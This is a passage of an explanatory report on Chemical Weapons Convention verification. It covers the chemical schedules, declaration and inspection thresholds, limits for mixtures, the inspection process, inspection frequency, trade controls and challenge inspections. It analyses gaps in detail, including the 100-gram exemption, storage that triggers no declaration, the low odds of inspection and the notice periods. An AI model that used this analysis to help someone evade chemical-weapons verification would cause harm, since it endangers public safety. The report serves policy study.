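The OPCW's technical work includes unlisted relatives of scheduled chemicals. Its inspectors identify chemicals by comparing their measurements with a database of reference data. An OPCW (2026) report of the group of experts who check those data describes three new classes for unscheduled chemicals, covering relatives of the lewisites, of Schedule 2 chemicals and of Schedule 3 chemicals. Adding data on such chemicals helps inspectors to recognise them, but does not oblige anyone to declare them.

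Other gaps concern different forms of a molecule that is already on a list. Many chemicals can form salts, and chemists can replace an atom with a heavier or lighter version of the same element, called an isotope, to trace the molecule in an experiment. The OPCW's scientific advisers recommend treating salts, isotopic forms and mirror-image forms like the parent chemical. Some entries, such as the one for VX, expressly include salts, while the entry for nitrogen mustards does not mention them. The advisers reject the inference that the drafters meant to leave those salts out.

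Searching the schedules by registry number can miss chemicals that a family entry covers. The Chemical Abstracts Service, a division of the American Chemical Society, assigns a unique number to each substance reported in the scientific literature, and companies and customs forms use these numbers because they are short and the same in every language. But each number identifies one substance, while a family entry can cover thousands. Entry 1.A.01 gives numbers only for sarin and soman. Someone who searched the schedule for the number of any other member would find nothing and might conclude that the chemical was unscheduled.

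The numbers are unreliable even for sarin. Pontes (2019), in *What Is The Language of Chemistry?*, an OPCW poster, shows that sarin's mirror-image forms, isotopic versions and hydrates (forms combined with water) have their own numbers. Sarin also has dozens of names, including several in Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Its formula, which gives the number of atoms of each element, does not uniquely identify it either, because other chemicals share that formula. Pontes concludes that the structure is the most informative description because it shows how the atoms connect. A chemist can compare a structure directly with a family entry, but shipping documents usually give only a name or a number.

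### Customs officers and structure-checking software

*The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes how customs officers compare the chemicals on an export declaration with several overlapping control lists. They have to do this quickly, and few of them are chemists. The declaration may use a synonym that is not on the lists, or include trade information that a non-specialist cannot separate from the chemical's name. Thousands of declarations can arrive in a day, and companies lose money when an officer holds a shipment without good reason.

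Families make it much harder to tell whether a chemical is listed. According to the Stimson Center, deciding whether a molecule belongs to a family is time-consuming for a trained chemist and extremely difficult for an officer with no training in chemistry. The officer would have to draw the molecule from its name, find the core and check every attached group against the entry's limits.

The OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database* (2022) is a searchable list for customs authorities, industry and the national offices that prepare declarations. The OPCW updates it as states declare new chemicals. It works well for chemicals it already contains, but because it lists family members individually, a search that finds nothing does not prove that a chemical is unscheduled.

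Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2021), in *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare*, proposed checking chemicals against the family descriptions themselves. Cheminformatics is the use of computers to organise and compare chemical information. Their prototype, the NCCT, converts a name, registry number or drawing into a structure in standard form, then looks for a match in eight control lists, including the three schedules. Because the program stores each family as a core with variable positions, it can recognise a member that nobody has entered in a database.

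The team tested the prototype in June, October and November 2022. According to the Stimson Center, it could quickly convert a name or number and find the matching entry "under the right circumstances". Conversion was less dependable, and testers had to look up some chemicals in outside databases to make their searches work. The program could not pick out the relevant words from a customs form or process several chemicals at once. It ran only on a computer with commercial software installed, and users found the interface difficult. The team concluded that front-line officers could not use it directly.

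Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing* reports that a Canadian defence research agency also tried the tool at the CAPEX 2022 event. The tests support the claim that a computer can apply family entries. The 2023 account of the project gives no error rates, however, so it is unclear how often the tool would miss a controlled chemical or stop a harmless one.

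Costanzi has since built a successor, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists. American University, where he teaches, describes it as a free web application with its own software for converting names into structures. This deals with two of the prototype's main faults, the need to install it and its dependence on commercial software. The university's announcement does not include test results, so it is unclear how well the new program handles the awkward names that the prototype could not handle.

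No program of this kind can detect a false declaration. If an exporter declares a listed chemical under the name of a harmless solvent, the software will correctly report that the solvent is not on any list. Identifying the actual contents requires laboratory analysis of a sample.

### Choosing how wide to make an entry

The case for wide families is strongest where the chemicals have little civilian use. Many of the 3,516 molecules in the sarin family might make poor weapons, and nobody has tested most of them. Including them has little effect on industry, because hardly any company wants to make them. A narrower entry that named only the agents found in past arsenals would let a state work on a closely related molecule without declaring it. The general-purpose criterion would still apply to that molecule, but inspectors would have no routine reason to look for it.

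A broad entry causes more problems when the chemicals it covers have commercial uses. Entry 2.B.04 covers flame retardants because they share one bond with nerve agents, even if a particular product would be useless for making weapons. The entry exempts one commercial product with this bond, fonofos, by name, but such exemptions help only products that the drafters knew about. Any new product with the same bond is automatically on Schedule 2, and states would have to change the Annex to exempt it.

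The table of entries is consistent with this trade-off. Half of the entries on Schedule 1 are families, while Schedule 3, where civilian use is greatest, has none. Triethanolamine, for example, is a Schedule 3 precursor found in personal care products. An entry for all its structural relatives could cover many more ordinary products, and manufacturers would have to check each one. Listing only the single chemical loses some protection against variants, but it gives a large industry a rule it can follow.

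The Australia Group, an informal association of governments that coordinates export controls, names the precursors on its list one by one. Costanzi and colleagues argue that automated checking would make it practical for more control lists to cover families of chemicals, and so close possible loopholes. Their argument is sound for the work of checking, which falls mainly on customs officers and exporters. But automation would not reduce the burden on a manufacturer whose harmless product matches a family's description, since a more accurate program would only identify that product more reliably.

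## The quantities that trigger a declaration

A company that handles a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical has to declare its site only if the yearly amount exceeds a declaration threshold. If the amount also exceeds an inspection threshold, the site is subject to routine inspection. Both thresholds are in the Convention's Verification Annex, which governs declarations and inspections. Part VI covers Schedule 1, Part VII covers Schedule 2, Part VIII covers Schedule 3, and Part IX covers plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals.

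The table follows the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, using the government copy on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site and, for Schedule 2, the Federation of American Scientists' copy. All amounts are for one calendar year.

| Chemical and place | Activity that counts | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, single small-scale facility | Production | Any amount | Any amount |
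| Schedule 1, one other facility for protective work (limit 10 kg) | Production | Any amount | Any amount |
| Schedule 1, research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities (limit 10 kg each) | Production | More than 100 g | More than 100 g |
| Schedule 2, BZ | Production, processing or consumption | More than 1 kg | More than 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals (amiton and PFIB) | Production, processing or consumption | More than 100 kg | More than 1 tonne |
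| Schedule 2, precursors | Production, processing or consumption | More than 1 tonne | More than 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | More than 200 tonnes in total at the site | More than 200 tonnes in total at the site |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | More than 30 tonnes of one chemical in one plant | More than 200 tonnes of one chemical in one plant |

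### Limits on Schedule 1 chemicals

The Annex allows a state party to hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time. A state may also acquire no more than one tonne in a year, whether it makes the chemicals, takes them from old weapons stocks or receives them from another state. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection. The types and quantities must also be "strictly limited to those which can be justified" for these uses, so a state whose laboratories need 200 grams may not keep 900 kilograms, even though that is less than a tonne.

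Most production must take place at a single small-scale facility approved by the state. The Annex limits the equipment there as well as the output. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These rules restrict how quickly a government could build up a stock if it decided to break the treaty, and inspectors can check the vessel sizes.

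States may also approve production in smaller amounts elsewhere. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing masks and detectors. Any number of facilities may each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, provided the country stays within its one-tonne ceiling.

Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes do not have to declare anything and are not routinely inspected. This exemption does not cover protective work, so a defence laboratory making 50 grams of a nerve agent to test filters must do so at one of the two kinds of declared facility. One rule applies to "more than 100 g" and the other to "less than 100g", so a laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams is covered by neither.

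Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals between countries have no such minimum. Both governments must notify the Technical Secretariat at least 30 days before any transfer. This caused difficulty for laboratories that send tiny amounts of saxitoxin, an algal toxin on Schedule 1, abroad for medical and diagnostic work. A change to Part VI, which OPCW records as taking effect on 31 October 1999, removed the waiting period for saxitoxin transfers of 5 milligrams or less for these purposes. Both governments must still notify the Secretariat by the time of the transfer and include it in their annual declarations.

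### How Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 differ

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to companies that produce, process or consume a chemical. Processing means physically treating the chemical, for example by purifying it or mixing it into a product, without converting it into another chemical. Consumption means converting it into another chemical. The Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production.

A Schedule 2 site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to do so in the next one. For Schedule 3, only the previous year and the next year count. A company that cuts production below the threshold can therefore stop declaring a Schedule 3 chemical sooner than a Schedule 2 chemical.

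Schedule 2 declarations give the total amount of each chemical that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. Schedule 3 declarations give only the range in which production falls. Part VIII, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the ranges at 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000 tonnes. A site that doubles its output from 40 to 80 tonnes reports the same range in both years.

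None of these thresholds is based on how much of a chemical a site stores. A warehouse that does not make, process or consume a scheduled chemical therefore cannot exceed one, and the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025), a guide for British companies, does not count repackaging or distribution as processing. A company holding far more phosgene than it can use would not have to declare the site if another company had produced the phosgene, so the declarations would not draw attention to the excess.

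National totals fill part of this gap. Each state must report how much of each Schedule 2 chemical its companies produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it reports production, imports and exports. The UK government collects figures for these totals from companies that handle the chemicals, including some whose sites are too small to declare. The OPCW sees the amounts from those sites as part of the national total, without learning which site they came from.

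### Plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals

Part IX covers plants whose products are on none of the schedules, because a state could use their equipment to make other chemicals. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) attributes their inclusion to their "versatile production capabilities". The United States' proposed *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) likewise described the purpose as identifying facilities that could produce chemical warfare agents or precursors.

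Part IX applies to plants that produce discrete organic chemicals. NACWC's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines these as all compounds of carbon identifiable by name, structural formula or registry number, except carbon's oxides, its sulfides and metal carbonates. The definition covers acetic acid and ethanol but not carbon dioxide or chalk. Part IX excludes sites that produce only explosives or hydrocarbons (the compounds of carbon and hydrogen that make up most of crude oil). The Indian guidance also exempts most polymers.

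A site must make a declaration if it synthesised more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in total during the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for any single chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. According to NACWC, chemicals containing these elements matter more because some are used to make chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2. Among well-known weapons, sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and sulfur mustard contains sulfur.

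The lower threshold affects what a site must declare more than whether it can be inspected. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of a sulfur compound has to declare it, but under Part IX, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the compound alone does not make the site subject to inspection. If the same site makes another 150 tonnes of organic chemicals, its total exceeds 200 tonnes and it can be inspected on that basis.

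This category is by far the largest. In the latest year shown in a chart by NACWC, India declared 574 such facilities, compared with 41 for Schedule 2, 39 for Schedule 3 and one for Schedule 1. Nearly nine in ten of the facilities it declared were therefore included because of what they might be able to make.

Production volume is a rough guide to how easily a plant could switch to making other chemicals. A plant that makes 250 tonnes of acetic acid a year and nothing else must be declared, even though it may be hard to adapt. A flexible plant that makes a total of 150 tonnes a year of many different chemicals does not have to be declared, unless one of them contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine and exceeds 30 tonnes. But a company knows its tonnage and an inspector can check it against records, whereas a test of flexibility would require a technical judgement about every plant.

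### Mixtures at low concentration

Many products contain a scheduled chemical mixed with other substances. Parts VII and VIII generally exempt mixtures with a low concentration of the chemical, unless the ease of recovering it and its total weight pose a risk to the treaty's object and purpose. The drafters left the figures to the Conference of the States Parties. OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999) established that the amount of the chemical and its concentration would both matter, and two later decisions set the figures.

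The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000) exempts from declaration mixtures that contain 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 precursor or a Schedule 3 chemical. Delegations could not agree on a limit for the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2, so they asked the Scientific Advisory Board to study them. The Board reported in 2001, but the Conference did not settle the question until December 2009, after a review conference in 2008 had "noted with concern" that it was still open.

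The second decision, OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009), sets two concentration limits for BZ, amiton and PFIB. A mixture containing 1 per cent or less of one of these chemicals needs no declaration, whatever its weight. A mixture containing more than 1 and up to 10 per cent needs none if the yearly amount of the chemical is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kilograms for BZ and one tonne for the other two. Above 10 per cent, the ordinary declaration thresholds apply. Only the weight of the scheduled chemical counts, so 40 tonnes of waste containing 5 per cent PFIB counts as two tonnes.

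National rules differ from these guidelines. The UK requires a declaration for any mixture with at least 1 per cent of one of these chemicals if the amount also exceeds the declaration threshold. American law is looser. In 1998 Congress prohibited reporting requirements for mixtures with less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical, and for years the regulations exempted mixtures with less than 30 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023), a US Commerce Department rule, lowered the limit for the three toxic chemicals to 10 per cent, the lowest the statute allowed.

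A factory whose waste contains PFIB shows the effect.

| PFIB in the mixture over a year | OPCW guidelines | British rule | American rule since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg at 0.5 per cent | No declaration | No declaration | No declaration |
| 500 kg at 5 per cent | No declaration | Declaration | No declaration |
| 2 tonnes at 5 per cent | Declaration | Declaration | No declaration |
| 500 kg at 20 per cent | Declaration | Declaration | Declaration |

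### Three plants

A company might run a plant that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene in its first year, 35 in its second and 250 in its third. The first year's output is below the declaration threshold, so the OPCW learns of it only as part of the national total. Using up the phosgene immediately would not reduce the amount counted, because under British guidance a chemical that the plant makes and consumes in one sequence still counts if it is stable enough to isolate.

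The planned 35 tonnes would put the site over the 30-tonne threshold. Its government must declare the plan to the OPCW at least 60 days before the second year begins, and must report the plant's actual production within 90 days after the year ends. If the company decides to expand only in the middle of the year, the government must declare the additional activity at least five days before it starts. Both declarations place the site in the range of 30 to 200 tonnes, so the OPCW knows about the site but cannot routinely inspect it.

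At 250 tonnes, the site is in the next range and above the inspection threshold. It becomes eligible for inspection when the company anticipates producing that much in the coming year. If production falls to 25 tonnes in the fourth year, the site remains eligible that year because of its output in the third, but it is no longer eligible in the fifth.

Splitting production between plants on the same site would not avoid a declaration in Britain. The UK government gives the example of three plants on one site that make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical. None exceeds the 30-tonne threshold, but the site total of 40 tonnes does, so the company must declare all three.

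The second plant makes four tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for dye manufacturers. Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 precursor, so the plant must declare its production, but four tonnes is below the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. A customer that turns two tonnes of it into dyes must also make a declaration, though a customer using phosgene would not have to. A customer that buys only an ink containing 20 per cent thiodiglycol is exempt under the rule for mixtures. If the producer makes 12 tonnes in one year and then stops, its site remains open to inspection for three more years.

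The third plant makes 100,000 tonnes of chlorine, more than 3,000 times the declaration threshold for phosgene, but the company has nothing to declare. Chlorine is not on any schedule, and it is not a discrete organic chemical because it contains no carbon. If the company also uses the chlorine to make more than 200 tonnes of vinyl chloride, a carbon compound used in plastics, it has to declare the site for that product, but not the chlorine.

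### Military stockpiles and the cost to industry

The Annex gives no reasons for its figures, but one aim that fits their pattern is to detect militarily significant amounts, meaning enough to affect a battle or campaign. Part VI requires inspectors at the single small-scale facility to check in particular that the total does not exceed one tonne, which suggests that negotiators were chiefly worried about a state equipping its forces.

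The other aim is to limit the burden on industry. The thresholds rise with civilian trade, from 1 kilogram for BZ, which has little civilian use, to 30 tonnes for phosgene. A threshold of 1 kilogram for phosgene would require a declaration from every company that makes an appreciable amount of it. Both decisions on mixtures mention the "economic and administrative implications" for states parties, and the second also refers to the risks posed by the toxic chemicals on Schedule 2.

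Having two thresholds helps reconcile these aims. The declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds, according to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025). The OPCW can therefore learn about a growing site from declarations, which require only some paperwork, before the site is large enough to need an inspection.

American estimates suggest that paperwork is a smaller burden than inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the total burden of its main set of reporting and inspection requirements at 15,815 hours, including 12,117 for inspections and 762 for Schedule 2 declarations. The Bureau expected its 2023 change to create "few, if any, new reporting obligations", since amiton and BZ already came under arms export rules and makers of PFIB already declared their plants under Part IX. The regulator's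 figures do not show what a small company spends on working out whether it has to report. They suggest, however, that lowering a declaration threshold is much less burdensome than lowering an inspection threshold, at least for chemicals that few companies handle.

During the negotiations, industry objected more to which plants and activities would be included, as with the fourth schedule, than to the threshold quantities. The Dutch warning that undeclared plants could switch to making a listed agent was also about coverage. Part IX addresses much of that concern for large plants but very little of it for small ones.

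States parties have also criticised the uneven use of the rules on mixtures. In 2013 a review conference called for fuller implementation of the 2009 decision. OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) still asked governments whether they had put it into law and what difficulties they expected. Two factories with the same waste can therefore have different duties if they are in different countries, which weakens comparisons between countries and gives companies in the stricter one a reason to complain.

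### Amounts small enough to carry

An assassin or a terrorist group needs far less of a chemical agent than an army does. In 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult carried sarin onto Tokyo subway trains in plastic bags, and in 2018 the attackers in Salisbury, England, carried a Novichok agent in a perfume bottle. These amounts are far below the thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3. A theft of 10 kilograms from a plant that makes 30 tonnes a year would be one part in 3,000 of its output, too little to show up in a declaration that gives only a range of tonnages.

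Lower thresholds would do little about this. If states cut the Schedule 3 figure to three tonnes, many more companies might have to report, but the same theft would still be one part in 300. Inspectors who visit occasionally and check yearly totals are poorly placed to find a missing canister. Locks, stock records, background checks and police work are better suited to the task, and companies and national governments are responsible for those.

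The 100-gram exemption for Schedule 1 is harder to defend on these grounds, because it applies to the most dangerous chemicals and 100 grams could be more than an assassin needs. Removing it would require hospitals and universities to declare very small quantities, and a person making an agent in secret would not declare it anyway. A government can instead license these laboratories under its own law, without declaring every gram to the OPCW. How well that works depends on the government, and the Annex does not require governments to tell the OPCW which laboratories are using the exemption.

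## Inspections and trade controls on scheduled chemicals

A site above the inspection threshold can expect a visit from OPCW inspectors, who compare the plant with its government's declaration. These visits are routine and do not imply suspicion of the company, and a state party cannot refuse them. The thiodiglycol plant in the earlier example, now making 12 tonnes a year, would get a fairly thorough inspection because its product is on Schedule 2. If the plant is in Britain, the visit follows the steps in the UK government's guide for companies.

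### One plant, from notice to report

The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect using software that takes into account when inspectors last visited each plant and how much risk it appears to pose based on its declarations. For a Schedule 2 plant in Britain, the OPCW must notify the government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the site. Officials telephone the company as soon as they receive the notice.

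The team usually has two to four inspectors, all full-time OPCW staff. At the airport, British officials open the team's mandate, which states the aims of the inspection, and compare the team's equipment with an approved list. The officials have 12 hours to get the team to the plant. The mandate generally requires inspectors to verify that the declared data are correct, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to prohibited purposes.

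The company begins with a briefing, which may last up to three hours but usually takes only one. It covers the site's history and layout, its plants, and any scheduled chemicals there. Inspectors depend on this briefing because declarations do not describe manufacturing processes. They may then tour the site before agreeing on a plan with the company and the officials.

The physical inspection covers the plant that makes the thiodiglycol and usually also control rooms, warehouses, laboratories, waste treatment and disused buildings. Inspectors do not operate the equipment, but they may question staff or watch them take stock. The British checklist includes security fences, air filters, vapour detectors and the medicines in the first-aid room. Unusually strong protection against poisonous vapour would be hard to explain if the plant made only an ingredient for dyes.

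Inspectors then check the company's records for the previous three years and the current year to date. They calculate a mass balance, which compares the amount of the chemical the plant made or received with the amount that left it. For example, a plant that started a year with 2 tonnes in stock, made 12, sold 11 and lost half a tonne as waste should have 2.5 tonnes left. If its tanks held only 1.5 tonnes, the company would have to account for the missing tonne. Invoices, delivery notes and waste records make the balance harder to falsify, because a false production figure would have to agree with all of them.

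Inspectors can also test for scheduled chemicals, though they rarely do. Plant staff take the samples while the inspectors watch. The inspection team, usually with two extra members, then analyses them at the site or nearby. Samples go to outside laboratories designated by the OPCW only as a last resort and with the agreement of the British authorities. Analysis can reveal an undeclared chemical even when the company's records are in order.

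Within 24 hours of finishing, the team writes its preliminary findings. The company and the officials can suggest corrections before the team leader and a government representative sign them. The final report usually follows within two weeks and sorts any problems into three grades:

- A request for further information covers minor errors, such as an outdated address or the wrong product code.
- An "issue requiring further attention" covers serious errors, such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong tonnage, which the government must correct.
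- An "uncertainty" means that inspectors could not complete the mass balance or rule out Schedule 1 chemicals, because the company lacked records or did not give them enough access.

Uncertainties are rare and attract other governments' attention because they leave open whether the state is complying with the treaty. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution.

### How inspections become lighter

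The treaty allows less intrusive inspections for chemicals that pose less risk. In the table, the rules come from the UK government's guide and the counts from OPCW (2025), an official report on the treaty's implementation in 2024. The last two rows are calculated from those counts.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Unscheduled organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 24 hours before arrival in the country | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site |
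| Maximum length of inspection | No limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Past years of records checked | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Declarable sites | 28 | 457 | 400 | 4,617 |
| Sites open to inspection | 28 | 229 | 374 | 4,441 |
| Inspections in 2024 | 11 | 42 | 10 | 137 |
| Average interval at the 2024 rate | 2.5 years | 5.5 years | 37 years | 32 years |
| Inspector days per inspection | 21 | 18 | 10 | 8 |

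The largest drop in inspection is between Schedules 2 and 3. Inspections differ little between Schedule 3 plants and plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals. Both get the same notice and time limit, and in 2024 the plants making unscheduled chemicals were slightly more likely to be inspected. Because there are so many of them, they also took up about half of the inspector days spent on these routine inspections.

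Inspectors also have less access at Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants than at Schedule 2 sites. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, an older training manual from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention for officials who escort inspectors, says that a Schedule 2 site has a facility agreement, which sets out in advance where inspectors may go and what they may do. Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants have no such agreement, so inspectors and their hosts must agree on access to records and to other parts of the site. The manual describes a visit to an unscheduled plant as "usually in the nature of a site tour". How much inspectors learn also depends partly on the country they are visiting. British guidance is more generous, telling companies of every kind to give inspectors full access to the areas they want to see, subject to concerns about confidentiality.

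### Choosing among 4,800 plants

The OPCW can return regularly to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites because there are few of them. For the roughly 4,800 inspectable Schedule 3 plants and plants making unscheduled chemicals, the Verification Annex requires random selection, weighted to spread inspections fairly between regions and to reflect what the Secretariat knows about each site. If a site has both types of plant and inspectors have visited it for either type, the OPCW treats it as already inspected, which reduces its chance of selection next time.

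The Annex also limits how many of these inspections a country can receive in a year. The combined limit for the two groups is three plus 5 per cent of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows that 66 organisations in Britain declared unscheduled organic chemicals in 2025 and none declared production of a Schedule 3 chemical. If each organisation counts as one site, the cap of three inspections plus 5 per cent of sites comes to 6.3, so Britain could receive at most six inspections that year, and it received three. In 2024 it had 70 declarations in the two groups, which gives a cap of 6.5, and it received six inspections. It also received the maximum number in 2015, 2016 and 2019, so the cap does limit inspections in practice.

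Any country with more than 340 sites reaches the upper limit of 20 inspections a year, and each further plant then reduces the average chance of inspection. India's 574 declared unscheduled facilities and 39 Schedule 3 facilities would give a figure of 33.65 without the cap. Its plants could expect a visit at most once in about 31 years, compared with once in 11 years for Britain's. A country with ten such sites could receive three inspections a year. The formula protects countries with large chemical industries from constant visits, but it also means that inspectors check a smaller share of their plants.

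### What inspectors find

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered to only 200 by 2024. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed a budget agreement to return to 241 in 2027. That increase is doubtful because a shortage of money has led the Secretariat to announce a pause in operations from December 2026.

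Inspectors mostly find clerical problems. In 2024 they asked for further information in 108 of the 200 inspections, recorded issues requiring further attention in 11, and recorded no uncertainties. Mistakes in declarations led to another three inspections at plants that were not subject to inspection. Inspectors took samples in six inspections, compared with 11 in 2015.

The lack of uncertainties is good evidence about the sites that inspectors visited, since they had enough access and records to finish their work, but it is weaker evidence about other sites. If selection were purely random at the 2024 rate, an unscheduled plant would have a 73 per cent chance of going ten years without an inspection, and a Schedule 2 plant a 13 per cent chance. The real odds differ because the OPCW considers risk and past visits, but a company planning to misuse an unscheduled plant could reasonably expect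 to go years without an inspection, and would have five days' notice before one.

A more basic limitation is that inspectors go only to sites that governments have declared. A government with a secret weapons plant has no reason to declare it, and clean inspections at every declared factory would not reveal it. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and later amended its declaration of its weapons programme 20 times, adding a production facility and four research facilities. A special OPCW team found the gaps by examining Syria's declarations, rather than through routine industry inspections.

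The evidence does not support the claim in OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) that its verification work ensures that scheduled chemicals "are used exclusively for purposes not prohibited". The UK government more modestly calls inspections a confidence-building measure intended to deter violations. Inspections make it riskier to use a declared plant for weapons work, because the operator must falsify several sets of records and may have to explain what inspectors find in a sample. This can push a violator toward a hidden site, which is more expensive to build and harder to supply than an existing factory.

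### Protecting business secrets

Companies worry that what inspectors learn about a new product or process will reach a competitor. Under the British guide, companies can use managed access, which limits what inspectors see while still letting them do their job. Staff can cover equipment, remove unrelated papers, log off computers or restrict a sensitive area to one or two inspectors. They can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose one of many filing cabinets, or a sample of documents from which the company may remove unrelated information.

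A company that uses these measures must still show that it complies with the treaty. If it hides a reactor, for example, it has to satisfy the inspectors that the reactor is not being used to make a Schedule 1 chemical. The UK government advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use would arouse suspicion and lead to more questions.

Other rules protect the information that inspectors do collect. The team locks and seals its workroom whenever it leaves. Before the team departs the site, British officials check that it has erased its computers' hard drives and is taking no documents without the company's consent. The company helps decide how secret the report should be, and OPCW staff may read commercially sensitive material only if their work requires it. Unauthorised disclosure of such information is a crime in Britain. The treaty provides for a commission to settle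 disputes about confidentiality.

The OPCW extends this protection to governments. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to keep its name secret, so the annual report still calls it only "a State Party". Confidentiality makes companies and governments more willing to cooperate, but it prevents outsiders from checking the OPCW's conclusions. The public can learn that 11 inspections in 2024 raised serious issues, but not which plants were involved or what was wrong.

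### Trade between countries

The Convention supplements plant inspections with trade rules for chemicals that leave the country. States parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to each other, and only for the few uses the treaty permits for these chemicals. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Since April 2000, states parties have also been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other.

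Schedule 3 chemicals may go to countries outside the treaty, but the exporting state must first obtain an end-use certificate from the recipient's government. In the certificate, that government lists the quantities, the uses and the names of the users, and promises that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and not transferred again. The exporting state has to rely on this promise because the OPCW cannot routinely inspect factories in countries that have not joined the treaty.

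The convention has 193 states parties, so these restrictions now affect trade with very few countries. According to the OPCW, seven states parties exported four Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries outside the treaty in 2023. States parties traded far more among themselves, about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals and 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals. They declared only 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals.

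The exporting and importing governments both declare their trade, so the OPCW can compare their figures. The two sides agreed on 28 of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers, and only the recipient reported the other one. Discrepancies were much more common in the larger trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, affecting 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold (70 per cent).

Many of these differences probably have innocent causes. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January falls in different years for the two countries, and a mixture may count under one country's rules but not the other's. A discrepancy is therefore poor evidence that someone has diverted a chemical. Real diversion is also harder to notice, because a missing shipment would be one of hundreds of unexplained differences. Comparing trade figures would be much more useful if governments recorded shipments in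 the same way.

### Challenge inspections

Under Article IX, any state party that suspects a violation can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection at any place in another state party. These inspections can cover undeclared sites and chemicals that are not on any schedule. States could therefore use them to enforce the general-purpose criterion at a warehouse full of chlorine or a laboratory working on a new agent.

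A state suspected of violating the treaty cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The state gets 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. Inspectors may then work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The state can use managed access to protect military or commercial secrets, but must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

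The UK government's guide states that no country has ever requested or received a challenge inspection. The OPCW confirms that none was requested in 2024. Its staff continue to train for them, and Britain has held practice exercises.

Several features of the procedure probably explain this. A request amounts to a formal accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it, even if it moved the evidence in time. Chemicals and equipment can disappear quickly. In January 2026 inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but the cylinders were gone. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says Syrian officials told the inspectors that the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a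 scrapyard. Syria had invited cooperation with the OPCW, and a hostile government would have had more reason to clear a site.

Governments also have less confrontational options. Article IX lets them ask another state for an explanation, and a country that believes it has suffered a chemical attack can request a technical assistance visit. Ukraine has received three of these visits. These procedures are easier to start, but they do not give inspectors the right to enter a suspected site in another country.

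The OPCW's staff cannot start an inspection of an undeclared site themselves. In March 2026, discussing reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, the Director-General said that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative". He had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action, so the matter remained with the states parties. The power to inspect an undeclared site therefore depends on a government being willing to make an accusation, and no government has used it in nearly three decades.

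## How a chemical is added: the Novichok decision of 2019

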